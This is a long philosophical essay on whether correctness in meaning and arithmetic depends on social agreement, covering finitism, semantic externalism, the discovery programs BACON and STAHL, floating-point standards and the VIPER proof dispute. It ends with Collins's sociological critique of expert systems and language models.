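Collin complains that Bloor offers a philosophical argument about rules instead of the sociological explanation he promised. Whether a sociological explanation is needed depends on who is asking. If a child asks why 1002 comes after 1000, "because you are adding two" is all she needs, and a list of social causes would be a strange reply. But "that is what the rule requires" would not help someone asking why British and French accountants treated depreciation differently, because both groups could say it about their own practice.

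## The objection that correctness does not depend on agreement

British and French accountants could not have settled their differences over depreciation by inspecting an office building, because inspection does not reveal the right rate. A jeweller who doubts a ring, however, can test the metal. If it is gilded brass, it was brass even when all her customers called it gold, and it would have been brass if nobody had ever tested it. Many philosophers think that words for natural things generally work like this, and that arithmetic depends even less on what people accept. On their view, agreement may explain how we come to share a word, but it does not make any use of the word correct.

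### What gold is

Kripke and another American philosopher, Hilary Putnam, gave this view its best-known form in the 1970s, some years before Kripke published the puzzle about quus. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, lakes and taps is a compound he labelled XYZ instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the planet's English-speaking inhabitants call it "water".

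Putnam set the story in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth might have had the same thoughts about what they drank. Putnam held that her word "water" still applied only to H2O, and her double's only to XYZ. If somebody had brought a bucket of XYZ to London, everyone there would have been wrong to call it water. Philosophers call this view semantic externalism, because it makes what a speaker means depend partly on her surroundings and on other speakers.

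On Putnam's account, people introduce a word like "water" with samples, such as the contents of a certain lake. They intend it to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of the samples, not whatever looks like them, even if they cannot yet say what makes two liquids the same. The samples and the nature of the liquid then fix the rest of the word's extension. In the same way, a few coins are enough to fix the extension of "gold", provided that they really are gold. Kripke held that because gold is the element with atomic number 79 (each atom has 79 protons), the word refers to that element in every possible situation, even one where some other metal looks exactly like it.

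This directly answers the argument from finite examples. Johnny's exemplars left open which features of the odd bird mattered. According to Kripke and Putnam, the bird's nature determines which features matter, and speakers do not have to know how. Kripke and Putnam can also take literally the townspeople's claim that the bird was a swan all along.

Like Bloor, Putnam held that speakers depend on one another. He said he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet he thought his word "elm" applied only to elms, because other people in his community could tell the difference. But in Putnam's account experts find out whether a tree is an elm, whereas in Bloor's the curator helps to make it correct to call a bird a goose.

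Putnam and Kripke agreed less than people often suppose. Hacking, in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*, traces their very different theories to the shared starting point that the things a word like "gold" refers to, rather than a description of them, specify its meaning. The difference matters here because Putnam, unlike Kripke, came to think that what makes two samples the same substance depends partly on our interests.

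### Same in what respect?

A finitist will reply that "same substance" is another phrase that people learned from examples and have to apply case by case. Non-finitists can also see the difficulty. Brzozowski (2013) points out that Putnam's talk of the "same liquid" presupposes something like a criterion of identity, a standard for when it is true that this is the same liquid as that.

Whether heavy water counts as water depends on the standard for being the same substance. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen in place of the ordinary one, freezes at almost 4 °C, and is poisonous to animals in large amounts. It is water if substances are the same when their atoms have the same numbers of protons, but not if the masses of the atoms must match too. People who pointed at a lake in 1750 and called it water had not chosen between these standards, and it is hard to see how the lake itself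 could have determined which one applied.

Jacob McDowell's *Externalism without Essentialism* mentions an older example from the historian G. E. R. Lloyd. Aristotle described heating sea water and wine and collecting what evaporated, and he called the result water in both cases. The liquid from the wine would have been colourless and tasteless, with a little alcohol in it. Putnam wanted to say that Aristotle's word referred to H2O, as ours does. Lloyd warns that saying Aristotle was mistaken about the wine attributes to him the modern idea of a chemically pure substance. If some of his samples came from wine, and he had no interest in chemical purity, we cannot tell from his samples which kind of sameness he had in mind.

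Putnam conceded much of this. He thought that whether two things are the same depends on what sort of thing we are asking about, so a table with a new leg is the same table but not the same collection of atoms. This let him answer the philosopher Avrum Stroll, who had argued that if water is H2O and ice is H2O, then water must be ice. Putnam could reply that they are the same substance but not the same in every way. He also allowed that "water" may mean the chemically pure liquid in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan in another. But he still insisted that a scientist who discovered XYZ would have to say that it was not water.

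Jacob McDowell argues that Putnam had no right to insist on this. Putnam thought a liquid's composition important because it explains how the liquid behaves. The philosopher Erik Curiel lists properties of water that its composition explains, including its specific heat, viscosity, electrical resistance and refractive index. The links are so close that if a liquid with a different composition had all of water's properties, the quantum theory of chemistry would be wrong. Chemists who discovered XYZ would therefore lose their reason for sorting liquids by composition. What they ought to call it would depend on the theory that replaced the old one, which nobody can predict. Kuhn took a similar view of such cases. He doubted that essences fix natural kinds. According to Kuukkanen, he held instead that sets of similar and dissimilar things, like those from which Johnny learned "swan", fix what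 a word refers to.

Kripke could answer that gold is a natural kind regardless of our interests. But a gold coin is a sample of metal as well as of gold, and both are real kinds. Somebody has to mean one rather than the other, and Kripke's own sceptic would ask what makes it true that they mean that one.

The finitist reply therefore works against the claim that samples and nature alone fix a term's extension, but it is weaker once people have settled on a standard. If they treat gold as the element with 79 protons, the jeweller's customers cannot change whether the atoms in her ring meet that standard by agreeing that they do. A finitist may respond that people also have to extend "proton" and "79" to new cases, but this is the general argument about rules again and does not rely on anything specific to chemistry.

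Bloor can easily accept the case of the ring. The customers call it gold, but their practice also includes deferring to tests, so their agreement about one ring does not make it gold even by their own standard. The Londoners of 1750 are harder for him, because they had no test that would have excluded XYZ. He can say that they were right to call XYZ water and that their descendants would have revised this. Or he can say that they were already deferring to tests that nobody had yet invented, but then he has accepted much of Putnam's view.

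### A sum that everybody gets wrong

A sum raises the problem of everyone being wrong without the complication of hidden structure. Suppose a village has 347 sacks of grain in one barn and 286 in another, and the steward adds them up. He forgets to add the 1 carried from the units column, so he writes 2 instead of 3 in the tens column and announces 623 sacks, ten too few.

Two clerks check the sum and make the same slip, so the villagers enter 623 in their accounts and teach it to their children as an example. Nobody says 633, and the villagers would correct anyone who did. They have accepted 623 in every way that collective acceptance requires. If collective acceptance makes an answer right, as it makes a disc a coin, then 623 is right and 633 would be a mistake. But most people will say that 633 is right and the whole village is wrong. A determinist can easily explain why, since he holds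 that the rule for adding had already fixed 633 as the answer.

A finitist could appeal to later revision. Suppose that next year a new clerk checks the sum and shows the others the ten that everybody forgot. They change the accounts and say that the total was 633 all along. The finitist treats "all along" as part of what they now accept. This makes sense of people saying that they used to be wrong, and even that we may all be wrong now, if this means that we may change our minds one day.

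But if the barns burn down and nobody ever looks at the sum again, it follows that the villagers were never wrong. It also follows that if they had begun with 633 and changed it to 623 through the same slip, 633 would have been wrong all along. The finitist might count only the revisions that people would make if they checked carefully, but he then has to describe careful checking without saying that it is the kind that finds the right answer.

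*Meaning in time* (Reinikainen, 2022) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Mark Wilson in which it is more plausible that later use settles what a word meant. Wilson imagined islanders, the Druids, who have never seen anything fly except birds. When an aeroplane passes overhead, they call it a great silver bird. If they had first found it on the ground after a crash, they would have called it a great silver house, and would later have concluded that some houses can fly. Did their word "bird" cover aeroplanes before any arrived? Reinikainen accepts that meanings have histories, but he rejects both the idea that one of these stories reveals what the word had really covered and the idea that later use can change what it had meant.

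That is a sensible verdict on the Druids, whose training had not settled how to classify aeroplanes. But the villagers already had a method of adding, which they used every day. When the new clerk points to the missing ten, they do not feel they are deciding how to extend the method to an unfamiliar case.

So the finitist does better to say that 623 conflicts with the community's other commitments. The villagers accept that one must add what one carries. They also accept that 350 and 286 make 636, and that 347 is 3 less than 350, which gives 633. If they take 286 away from 623, they get 337, not 347. By the standards of their own web of beliefs, giving up one total is a far smaller change than giving up carrying.

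This preserves much more of what we ordinarily say. The villagers are wrong now, before anyone notices, and they would have been wrong even if the barns had burned down. A girl who said 633 would be right even if everyone else disagreed. It also fits how the new clerk persuades the others, by going through the columns rather than collecting votes.

If the accepted way of adding conflicts with 623 although nobody has noticed, as the finitist now says, then what the villagers accept already has a consequence that they have not drawn. The finitist denied this when he said that nothing already in place fixes the next step. If he replies that there is no conflict until people recognise one, he returns to later revision, with all its problems. The villagers could also remove the conflict by making an exception for 347 and 286, with matching exceptions in their subtraction. That would be strange,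 but a finitist cannot say that the meaning of "add" forbids it.

An analogy with forged money might help Bloor. A forged banknote that nobody detects is still a forgery, although everyone accepts it, because people also accept a general rule about who may print banknotes. Bloor could likewise say that acceptance makes the method of adding right, and that the method makes the total wrong. This is the most plausible version of his view, but it requires the general rule to settle a case that nobody has thought about, at least where anyone with the usual training would agree once they saw the slip. Reinikainen favours some position between unlimited finitism and the idea that meanings settle every possible case in advance. A finitist who wants to allow that everyone can be wrong at once needs a position of that kind.

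A more radical finitist could refuse to look for anything further. Barnes and Bloor wrote in 1982, in a passage that Kusch quotes, that a relativist attaches no sense to the idea that some standards are really rational, as distinct from locally accepted as rational. The finitist could say the same of "wrong". On this view, once we have described what the villagers accept, what they would revise and which of their other beliefs conflict with it, there is no further fact about whether 623 was really wrong.

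This is consistent, but it puts the finitist at odds with the people he is describing. Roth takes up John Horton's criticism of Winch, about a man who loses his Christian faith. The man thinks his former beliefs are false, and doesn't compare the change to losing interest in cricket and becoming keen on baseball. His friends who still hold those beliefs think he is mistaken. They all agree there is a right answer, so an observer who says there is none disagrees with both sides. Villagers who change 623 to 633 likewise think they have found the right total, not just one that suits their other beliefs better. Bloor can hardly ignore this, since he treats right and wrong as the participants' own ideas.

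Kripke avoids the difficulty because he never defined the right answer as the one nearly everybody gives. He can say the whole village was wrong, for the same reason the new clerk gives.

### What binds a whole community

The philosopher John McDowell raised a deeper complaint in "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984). He was criticizing Crispin Wright, who had read Wittgenstein as saying that each speaker answers to the community's agreement, while the community answers to no authority and so has no standard to meet. McDowell thought this reading loses the idea that meaning binds us. We ordinarily think of understanding a word as something like signing a contract. On this view, someone who understands "add" is committed to 633 in this case, whether or not anyone else notices. McDowell argued that if nothing binds the community, then nothing binds its members either, and each of them merely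 risks falling out of step with the rest.

McDowell thought that shared customs are essential to meaning, and he did not want to return to a state of mind that contains every future step. But he refused to describe those customs without mentioning meaning, as people making similar noises and approving of one another's. He thought that if we start from that description, we can never recover the idea that anyone ought to say anything.

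Bloor can answer that people are often bound by arrangements that they maintain. No authority is above the world's chess players as a group, yet a player who moves a bishop straight ahead has broken a rule. This reply is fair for individuals, but it does not help with the village, where everybody accepted 623 and so nobody departed from what the others did. McDowell can say that the villagers failed to live up to their own understanding of addition. To say anything similar, Bloor has to appeal to the villagers' other commitments, and so to consequences of those commitments that the villagers have not yet drawn.

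Roth, who doubts that people share meanings at all, makes the related complaint that Bloor cannot say what a mismatch between rule and experience would be. In his 1983 book, Bloor had recognized the danger that every class might eventually include everything, which he called the "problem of wide-open texture." He tried to limit this by tying each word to paradigm cases. He thought that links to those cases are tacitly present in what people do, and that people have an inborn sense of which things belong together.

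In reply, Roth says that only a creature with a mind can have anything tacitly present to it, so Bloor has put meaning back in the head, which finitism was supposed to rule out. If the inborn sense of likeness explains meaning instead, it is unclear why society is necessary.

When one person makes a mistake, Bloor can avoid this dilemma by pointing to what the others expect. But in the village, the others all expect 623, so any mismatch must be between that total and the villagers' own training or their inborn sense of how to go on. Roth overstates his case when he treats any appeal to training or instinct as a retreat into individual psychology, since Bloor always included both in his list of causes. But training and instinct explain what people tend to do, and on this occasion all the villagers accepted 623.

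### Could anyone understand finitism if it were true?

According to Tyfield (2008), in *The impossibility of finitism*, finitists are in worse trouble than this, because their view is intelligible only if it is false. He was asking whether economists who study the effects of money on science should take SSK as their model. He accepts the finitists' case against determinism, since no formulation of a rule can exclude every unintended reading. He thinks that they go wrong in what they conclude from it. One can set out his argument in six steps:

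1. No rule or meaning fixes one unique next application.
2. Either a meaning fixes one unique next application, or it does not limit the next application at all.
3. So, if finitism is right, meanings do not limit their next applications at all.
4. If a rule did not limit its applications at all, it would have no content, and nobody could understand it or an argument about it.
5. We do understand the finitist's argument about a rule such as "+1".
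6. So meanings do limit their applications, and finitism is false.

Tyfield rejects the second step, which he thinks finitists depend on. He traces this step to extensionalism, the view that the meaning of a term is the set of things people have applied it to so far. A set of past cases either logically implies the next member or does not, so an extensionalist has no room for a meaning that guides people without compelling them. Tyfield replies that a rule can have many possible readings without being open to every reading, because "'many' does not equal 'any'".

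To support the fourth and fifth steps, he describes a child who is told to add 1 and writes 1, 11, 111. This strikes us as odd because we already know what "+1" means. Now suppose the child is told to "trung tring" instead, and he stands on his chair, or cries, or leaves the room. Nobody could use this example to argue for finitism, because we have no idea what "trung tring" requires, so nothing the child does can surprise us.

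The evidence that finitists accept the second step is mixed. Barnes, Bloor and Henry wrote that "a class is its accepted instances at a given point of time", which sounds like extensionalism. Bloor's remark that logic and meanings would let us take our concepts in any direction also supports Tyfield. But Barnes said explicitly that we need an alternative to extensional semantics. Tyfield acknowledges this, but answers that Barnes still asked the extensionalist's question about what determines whether a concept applies to the next case. Reinikainen quotes Bloor as saying that for a finitist there is no such thing as an extension, unless the word radically changes its significance. In practice, finitists describe something between compulsion and no guidance at all. Exemplars make some answers seem natural and others absurd, without making any answer compulsory. Finitists can therefore do without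 the second step, though Bloor's boldest statements suggest that he accepts it.

The fourth step has a different weakness. Even if logic places no limit on how people apply a rule, their habits, training and corrections can limit it severely. "Trung tring" has neither kind of limit. "+1" has a long history of use, which is enough to explain why 1, 11, 111 surprises us. The example shows that we can understand a rule only if it has an established use, which finitists have always said. It does not establish Tyfield's claim that a meaning must have a content of its own that limits how we use it, even when we act together.

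Tyfield has a better argument about interests. Barnes and his co-authors discussed a court case about a patent for aniline dyes, and said that the balance of power decided it rather than the weight of the arguments. Tyfield asks how judges could have known which verdict served their interests if words placed no limit on what a verdict meant. Even "make money" is a rule that somebody has to apply, and a precedent must constrain later courts to be a precedent at all. A finitist can reply that some causes, such as hunger or habit, need no interpreting. But a judge has to understand what a verdict would do before she can prefer it. Explanations by interests therefore work only if most of people's concepts are settled while one is in question. The studies of accountants met this condition, since nobody doubted that the managers knew what a profit was.

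Tyfield's alternative is that meanings are determinate without being fully determining. They constrain what people can do with them at a given time, although people can change them later. This would let him say that the villagers went against the meaning of "add". But 347 and 286 have only one correct sum. If the meaning of "add" rules out some responses, such as making porridge, but leaves both 623 and 633 open, the villagers have done nothing wrong. If it rules out every total except 633, it fixes a unique answer, and Tyfield must give up the first step of his argument in the case of arithmetic.

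### What a claim says and what it depends on

If two villages accepted different totals for the same sum, a finitist who holds that "wrong" can only mean wrong by local standards would seem to be a relativist about sums. The philosopher Paul Boghossian attacked relativism about justification in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). The relativist he describes holds that there are no absolute facts about what justifies what, and that no system of rules for forming beliefs is more correct than all the others. This relativist also holds a thesis about what people's claims mean, which is the relevant one here.

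Boghossian says that a relativist has to replace "Otto's belief in ghosts is unjustified" with "According to the system that I accept, Otto's belief in ghosts is unjustified." He modelled this on motion, since "The ship is moving" is incomplete until we say what it is moving in relation to. But the original claim implies that Otto ought not to believe in ghosts, whereas the replacement only describes what a system contains, so Otto could accept it and go on believing in ghosts.

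Boghossian adds that if the original claim is simply false, so are the system's general principles, since they are claims of the same type. It is hard to see how anyone could endorse a system that consists of falsehoods.

Kusch replies that SSK has never proposed any such replacement. A claim has meaning, and can be true or false, only if there are accepted precedents, a group of people with interests and values, and the possibility of consensus. These are conditions for making the claim, not part of its content. A woman who corrects a child's sum by saying that 347 and 286 make 633 needs a community that adds, just as she needs air to speak, but she is not talking about either. The child therefore cannot escape the correction by agreeing that people around here happen to say 633. Kusch adds that Boghossian's reasoning would apply to absolutists too. An absolutist also has a system, even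 if he thinks it the only correct one, so he would have to mention it whenever he made a claim.

Wright, who is not a relativist, suggested that a relativist should keep the content of the claim unchanged and call it true relative to a standard. He saw two problems with this. If the principles in the standard are themselves only relatively true, they need another standard, and so on without end. Also, a principle that is new to a group is not yet part of its standard, so it would count as false, and the group could never have good reason to adopt it.

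Kusch does not think the endless series is a problem. Precedents do rest on earlier precedents, but this is only a fact about their history, and nobody has to go back through it before making a judgement. He says that a system makes a new principle false only if the system includes a commitment against that principle. If the system includes no commitment either way, the group has to decide, for example by asking whether the principle would make its beliefs more coherent.

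Kusch's reply to Boghossian succeeds as an account of what people say. It also removes part of the earlier worry about Bloor's circle, because someone can call 1002 right without talking about other people's responses. But it does not explain what makes an answer true. Kusch says that claims are true relative to precedents and negotiations, but in the village the precedents for carrying support 633 while the consensus supports 623. If the consensus decides, the village cannot be wrong. If the precedents decide, 633 is correct even though everyone agrees on 623, and past use settles more than a finitist allows.

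Kusch's distinction allows a reply to the objection, but one that departs from Bloor's position. One can treat agreement as necessary for a practice of adding to exist, but not as what makes a particular answer right. In section 241 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines somebody asking whether human agreement decides what is true and false. He answers that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the *language* they use, which is not an agreement in opinions. In the next section he adds that what we call measuring depends partly on a certain constancy in the results. Similarly, the villagers have a practice of adding, by which 623 can be wrong, only because their totals nearly always match, and this is compatible with all of them getting one sum wrong.

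## What sociologists of science said about machines

A pocket calculator would have given the village the right total, 633. It belongs to no community and has no stake in the answer, so it looks like a counterexample to the idea that correctness depends on social life. In 1989 the philosopher Peter Slezak made a similar argument about scientific laws in the paper "Scientific Discovery by Computer as Empirical Refutation of the Strong Programme". To answer him, sociologists had to explain what people contribute when a machine gets something right.

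### A law of planetary motion with no society inside

Slezak relied on BACON, a series of programs that Herbert Simon, Pat Langley and their colleagues began writing in the late 1970s to look for laws in tables of numbers. Langley reported in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that one version had rediscovered Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and several others. Slezak pointed out that the program has no class interests, career or colleagues. He argued that if it can still get from the data to the law, reasoning from data is enough to explain such a discovery, and the Strong Programme is wrong to look for social causes.

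Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. The program needs only a few rules to find it, which Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, puts into plain words. If a quantity has the same value in every case, assume that it is constant. If two quantities increase together, consider their ratio. If one increases as the other decreases, consider their product. (Another rule checks for straight-line relations, which do not matter here.)

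The table applies these rules to four real planets, using modern figures from *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019). Distances are in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and periods are in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
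| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |

D and P increase together, so the program computes D/P. D/P decreases as D increases, so the program multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P increases as D/P decreases, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for all four planets. Nobody has to approve any of these steps, and a clerk who followed the same rules would get the same result.

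Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, who built BACON, claimed less for it than Slezak did. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (1981), they accepted that scientific inquiry is a social process that often involves many people over a long time, but argued that its component steps are the same kind of problem solving that people do elsewhere.

### What people did before and after the run

Harry Collins (not the Collin who criticised Bloor) and the philosopher Steve Fuller both replied to Slezak in the same issue of the journal, Collins in *Computers and the sociology of scientific knowledge* (1989). Both answered that people had chosen the data, prepared them for the program, and recognised the output as a law.

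The published details of BACON support them. In the first version's run, the planets were imaginary. They had distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, and the makers said that they had contrived these numbers to fit the law exactly. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, found another formula that fits them just as well:

P = (11D² + 85D − 36)/60.

For a fourth planet at distance 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and Heeffer's formula gives 69. At distance 0.25, Heeffer's formula gives a negative period, so anyone who knows what a period is would reject the formula, but BACON had only columns of numbers. It arrived at Kepler's law because its rules build ratios and products, which suit laws of that form.

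Data from real planets would rule out this formula, but they also require more human preparation. BACON.3 worked with realistic figures for six planets, including the angle between each planet and a fixed star as seen from the Sun. Heeffer found no table of this kind in the book where Kepler announced the law. Astronomers observe from the Earth, and to work out these angles they must already have decided that the planets go round the Sun. So before the program started, whoever prepared the table had settled the question that divided Galileo and Bellarmine.

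The makers also helped BACON with other laws. The sine law of refraction describes how light bends when it passes from one substance to another, and it relates the sines of two angles, not the angles themselves. According to Heeffer, the makers acknowledged that they had simply told BACON.4 to examine the sines. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), in *The Search for Regularity*, explain that the user of BACON.6 tells it which forms of law to consider. If the data are very noisy, the program returns several laws, and somebody then has to choose between them.

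If the makers had used Ptolemy's refraction table, which astronomers relied on for centuries, the program might have found a different law. The table's values for light passing from air into water fit the formula r = (33i − i²)/4 exactly, where i is the incoming ray's angle in tens of degrees and r is the refracted ray's angle in degrees. At 80 degrees the table gives 50, while the sine law gives about 47.6. According to Heeffer, ancient astronomers built such tables from steadily shrinking steps, so Ptolemy's figures already contained a theory of how nature ought to behave.

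The most telling example for the dispute is STAHL, another program from Simon's group, which works out what substances are made of. If people describe burning as the phlogiston chemists did, with charcoal and air turning into phlogiston, ash and air, STAHL's rules imply that charcoal consists of phlogiston and ash. Alai reports that the same rules give the modern compositions if people describe reactions as Lavoisier's followers did. This fits Bloor's symmetry tenet, since the same procedure produces both the false belief and the true one, and the difference comes from how people described what they saw.

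People also have to decide when numbers count as constant. Newton's version of the third law includes the planet's mass as well as the Sun's, so D³/P² is about a thousandth larger for Jupiter than for the Earth. A program that allowed differences of at most one part in ten thousand would therefore reject Kepler's law when it reached Jupiter. BACON's users answered Kuhn's question about "reasonable agreement" by setting a tolerance.

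Even then, fitting the data does not make a formula a law. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in astronomical units, follow the rule 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The rule works well as far as Uranus, if one counts the dwarf planet Ceres, but it puts Neptune at 38.8 instead of about 30. Heeffer thinks Kepler's formula is a law because it is part of Newton's larger theory. As Collins and Fuller would say, people made that judgement, but they had reasons for it that a determinist can also cite.

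Slezak showed that someone given the columns, the rules and a tolerance can arrive at D³/P² without a class interest or a loyal circle of colleagues. A historian who claimed that only a certain kind of society could take that step would be wrong. But under Bloor's causality tenet, social causes work alongside other kinds, so one step without a social cause does not refute it. To refute the Strong Programme, Slezak would have needed a program that also chose the variables and determined what counted as a fit, without relying on choices people had already made.

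The sociologists' reply also has a weakness. People build every machine, so if that alone made a machine's results social, no machine could ever count as evidence against their view. They have to show that what people contributed affected the result, as STAHL's descriptions and BACON's sines clearly did.

Another objection to BACON, made by the philosopher Donald Gillies, was that it had found nothing new. He was comparing it with other programs, such as GOLEM, which in 1991 produced previously unknown rules for predicting the structure of proteins. Alai doubts that these rules were laws of nature, since they failed in about a fifth of cases. Either way, Gillies's objection applied to Simon's programs, not to machines in general. It also doesn't show that society is needed, since a program could find something new in data that people had prepared.

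### Arithmetic by committee

Computers of that time did not all do arithmetic in the same way, so even the divisions in the table may have involved decisions, though they look like the one part of the search that did not. In "Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof" (1993), Donald MacKenzie, the Edinburgh sociologist who later wrote about accounting with Hatherly and Leung, described how engineers dealt with these differences.

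A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. A machine that keeps three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. But if we first add 0.4 to 0.4 and then add 100, the machine rounds 100.8 to 101. In ordinary arithmetic the order of additions makes no difference, so the designer of such a machine has to choose which familiar rule to break. In the 1960s and 1970s, different manufacturers made different choices. The mathematician William Kahan later recalled machines that treated a tiny number as different from zero in a comparison but as zero in a multiplication.

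In 1977 a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers began work on a common standard for floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a few digits and a power, like 1.03 × 10⁻⁹. One of the hardest disputes was over very small results. If the smallest number a machine can store with all three digits is 1.00 × 10⁻⁹, then the difference between 1.03 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.01 × 10⁻⁹, which is 0.02 × 10⁻⁹, is too small to store in the usual way. One proposal was to replace it with zero, which is simple and fast, but then two different numbers have a difference of zero. A program that checks that x and y differ before dividing by x − y would still divide by zero. The rival proposal, which Kahan supported, was to store 0.02 × 10⁻⁹ with fewer digits, but this makes the machine more complicated.

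The Digital Equipment Corporation already sold computers with its own arithmetic and preferred the first solution. Intel was designing a new chip and worked with Kahan on the second. So each company had an interest in the outcome, as Bloor would expect. Reasons mattered as well. Kahan recalled that Digital asked an outside expert on rounding errors to assess his proposal, and that the expert supported it. In 1985 the institute adopted a standard that included Kahan's solution.

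This is better evidence than Bloor's wheel with four positions, because real engineers had to choose between arithmetics and people now rely on their choice every day. But nobody on the committee doubted that 1.03 − 1.01 = 0.02. MacKenzie stressed that everyone accepted ordinary arithmetic and used it to judge the proposals, although it was not enough to select one of them. The committee negotiated how a machine with too few digits should depart from ordinary arithmetic. A determinist can accept all of this, since he never claimed that the meaning of "subtract" determines what an engineer should do when a machine runs out of digits.

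A later episode is awkward for the view that acceptance settles each answer. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium chip made mistakes in some divisions. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 it gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Many people had bought and trusted computers with this chip, and the answer was wrong before any of them noticed. Once the committee had made the standard, engineers could work out what it required in this case without consulting the committee again.

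### A proof that went to law

MacKenzie's second case concerned the word "proof". In the 1980s a research establishment of the British Ministry of Defence designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a failure could kill people. Its promoters said they had a mathematical proof that the design was correct. In 1987 Eloína Peláez, James Fleck and MacKenzie predicted that a court would soon have to decide what counts as a proof about a computer system. They thought mathematicians, logicians and engineers had different standards of proof and would fight over them once money and safety were at stake.

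The dispute began over how much of VIPER's design anyone had formally proved. The computer scientist Avra Cohn had used a theorem-proving program to check that some of the more detailed descriptions of the design agreed with the general specification. She warned that such a proof applies to a description of a chip, not to the chip itself. Two American reviewers, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, concluded that no formal proof connected the specification all the way to the circuit. Others thought Brock and Hunt were asking too much. Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, argued that if only formal derivations checked by machine count as proofs, most of mathematics is unproven.

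In January 1991 Charter Technologies, a company that had invested in selling VIPER, sued the ministry over its claims about the proof. The prediction had come true in a little over three years. But the company went into liquidation before the court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on what "proof" means.

The case shows that competent people can agree about which steps somebody carried out and still disagree about whether those steps amount to a proof. It gives less support to the idea that nothing determined whether they did. Thomas and the American reviewers may have used "proof" in two senses, each with clear requirements. The reviewers also found the missing links by going through the design, not by asking how many people accepted it.

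### The calculator and the person who reads it

Collins was more interested in what users do with the results of arithmetic than in how engineers agree on an arithmetic. In *Artificial Experts* (1990) he argued that a pocket calculator does not do arithmetic by itself as a person does, because its users constantly repair its output without noticing.

On a simple eight-digit calculator, 7 ÷ 11 × 11 can come out as 6.9999996, and the user writes down 7. A woman who is 5 feet 9 inches tall converts her height to centimetres by multiplying 69 by 2.54 and gets 175.26. She tells her tailor 175, because a person's height varies by more than a tenth of a millimetre during the day. An engineer converting the length of a steel rod may need the 0.26. The calculator displays the same digits for both, and they know what to do with them because they know what tailors and engineers need.

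Users do make these repairs, but they also rely on calculators to correct their own mistakes. If the village steward had added his sacks on a calculator, he would have seen 633 and abandoned his answer of 623. People repair the display when they are sure what it should have been and otherwise accept it. Designers can also take over some of the repairs. Many calculators keep extra hidden digits so that the user sees 7.

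Collins and Martin Kusch generalized this idea in *The Shape of Actions* (1998). They distinguished two kinds of action. In a mimeomorphic action, people aim to perform the action with the same movements each time, as a soldier does when saluting. In a polimorphic action, the right movements depend on the social situation. (They spelled the word with an "i" to suggest the Greek *polis*, a political community.) A greeting is polimorphic. Collins and Thorne explain in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) that a greeting repeated in a different setting may come across as a joke, an insult or a sign of madness.

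A machine can take over a mimeomorphic action by reproducing the movements, whether or not it understands anything. Carrying digits in a sum is mimeomorphic, while deciding how precisely to state one's height is polimorphic. So Collins can explain why machines are so good at arithmetic without agreeing with Slezak that they do everything people do with it.

Finitists have to be careful with this distinction, because even two salutes differ slightly, and people decide which differences to ignore. Collins and Kusch can accept this. For them, a salute is mimeomorphic because soldiers want it to look the same each time and do not care about the small differences that remain. The distinction is between two ways people treat their own actions, not between actions whose rules fix every step and actions whose rules don't.

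### From written rules to written language

Collins first used these ideas against expert systems, programs that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. Finitism explains well why these programs ran into trouble. The specialists had relied on a sense of how to apply their rules, and they could not write that sense down.

Collins changed his argument because of neural networks, which learn from examples. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he says that they come much closer to human socialisation, the process by which people become members of a group and pick up its ways of doing things. If a network sorts badly written numerals into ten classes without anybody labelling them, it finds an order that people put there, which Collins calls "implicit supervision". A language model does something similar with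 sentences.

Collins thinks these models still lack the beginning of a human education. A small child learns to speak in a family that calls the same thing by the same name every day. He speculates that this is how the child gets her first idea of truth. A model starts with written text, which people normally reach only at school, and with far more of it than anybody could trust. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One had the wrong title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people.

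Collins argues that consciousness alone would not prevent such mistakes. He imagines a baby who is miraculously able to read and whose only introduction to the world is the internet. He thinks that even this conscious child would form no stable picture of the world. But he offers no evidence about such a child, and the example assumes that only a restricted upbringing can teach anyone which sources to trust.

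### Physicists, a fringe paper and some goats

Collins and the computer scientist Thorne add an argument about research, based on a survey from Collins's long study of the physicists who detect gravitational waves. Collins sent a few of them a paper in which a physics professor attacked the orthodox detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. They all chose to ignore it, though one said that it was professionally done.

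Their reasons were that they had never heard of the author or the journal, and that the author had achieved little. They also mentioned the paper's style, said that the journal and the paper kept citing the same few people, and recognised a typical attack on relativity. Collins added from his own knowledge that their training had directed their attention elsewhere. He and Thorne conclude that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking in small groups, and that language models have no access to these conversations.

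This is good evidence about how the physicists judged the paper. But Collins and Thorne did not ask any model to judge it, so their conclusion about models is an inference. Several of the physicists' reasons are also partly visible in published work, where a model could learn which journals physicists cite. Collins and Thorne admit that models might "stumble on" similar criteria this way. They object that physicists would not accept such statistics in place of their own sense of relevance, partly because the statistics would rule out every radical new idea. A better test would give physicists and models the same mixture of orthodox, fringe and promising papers.

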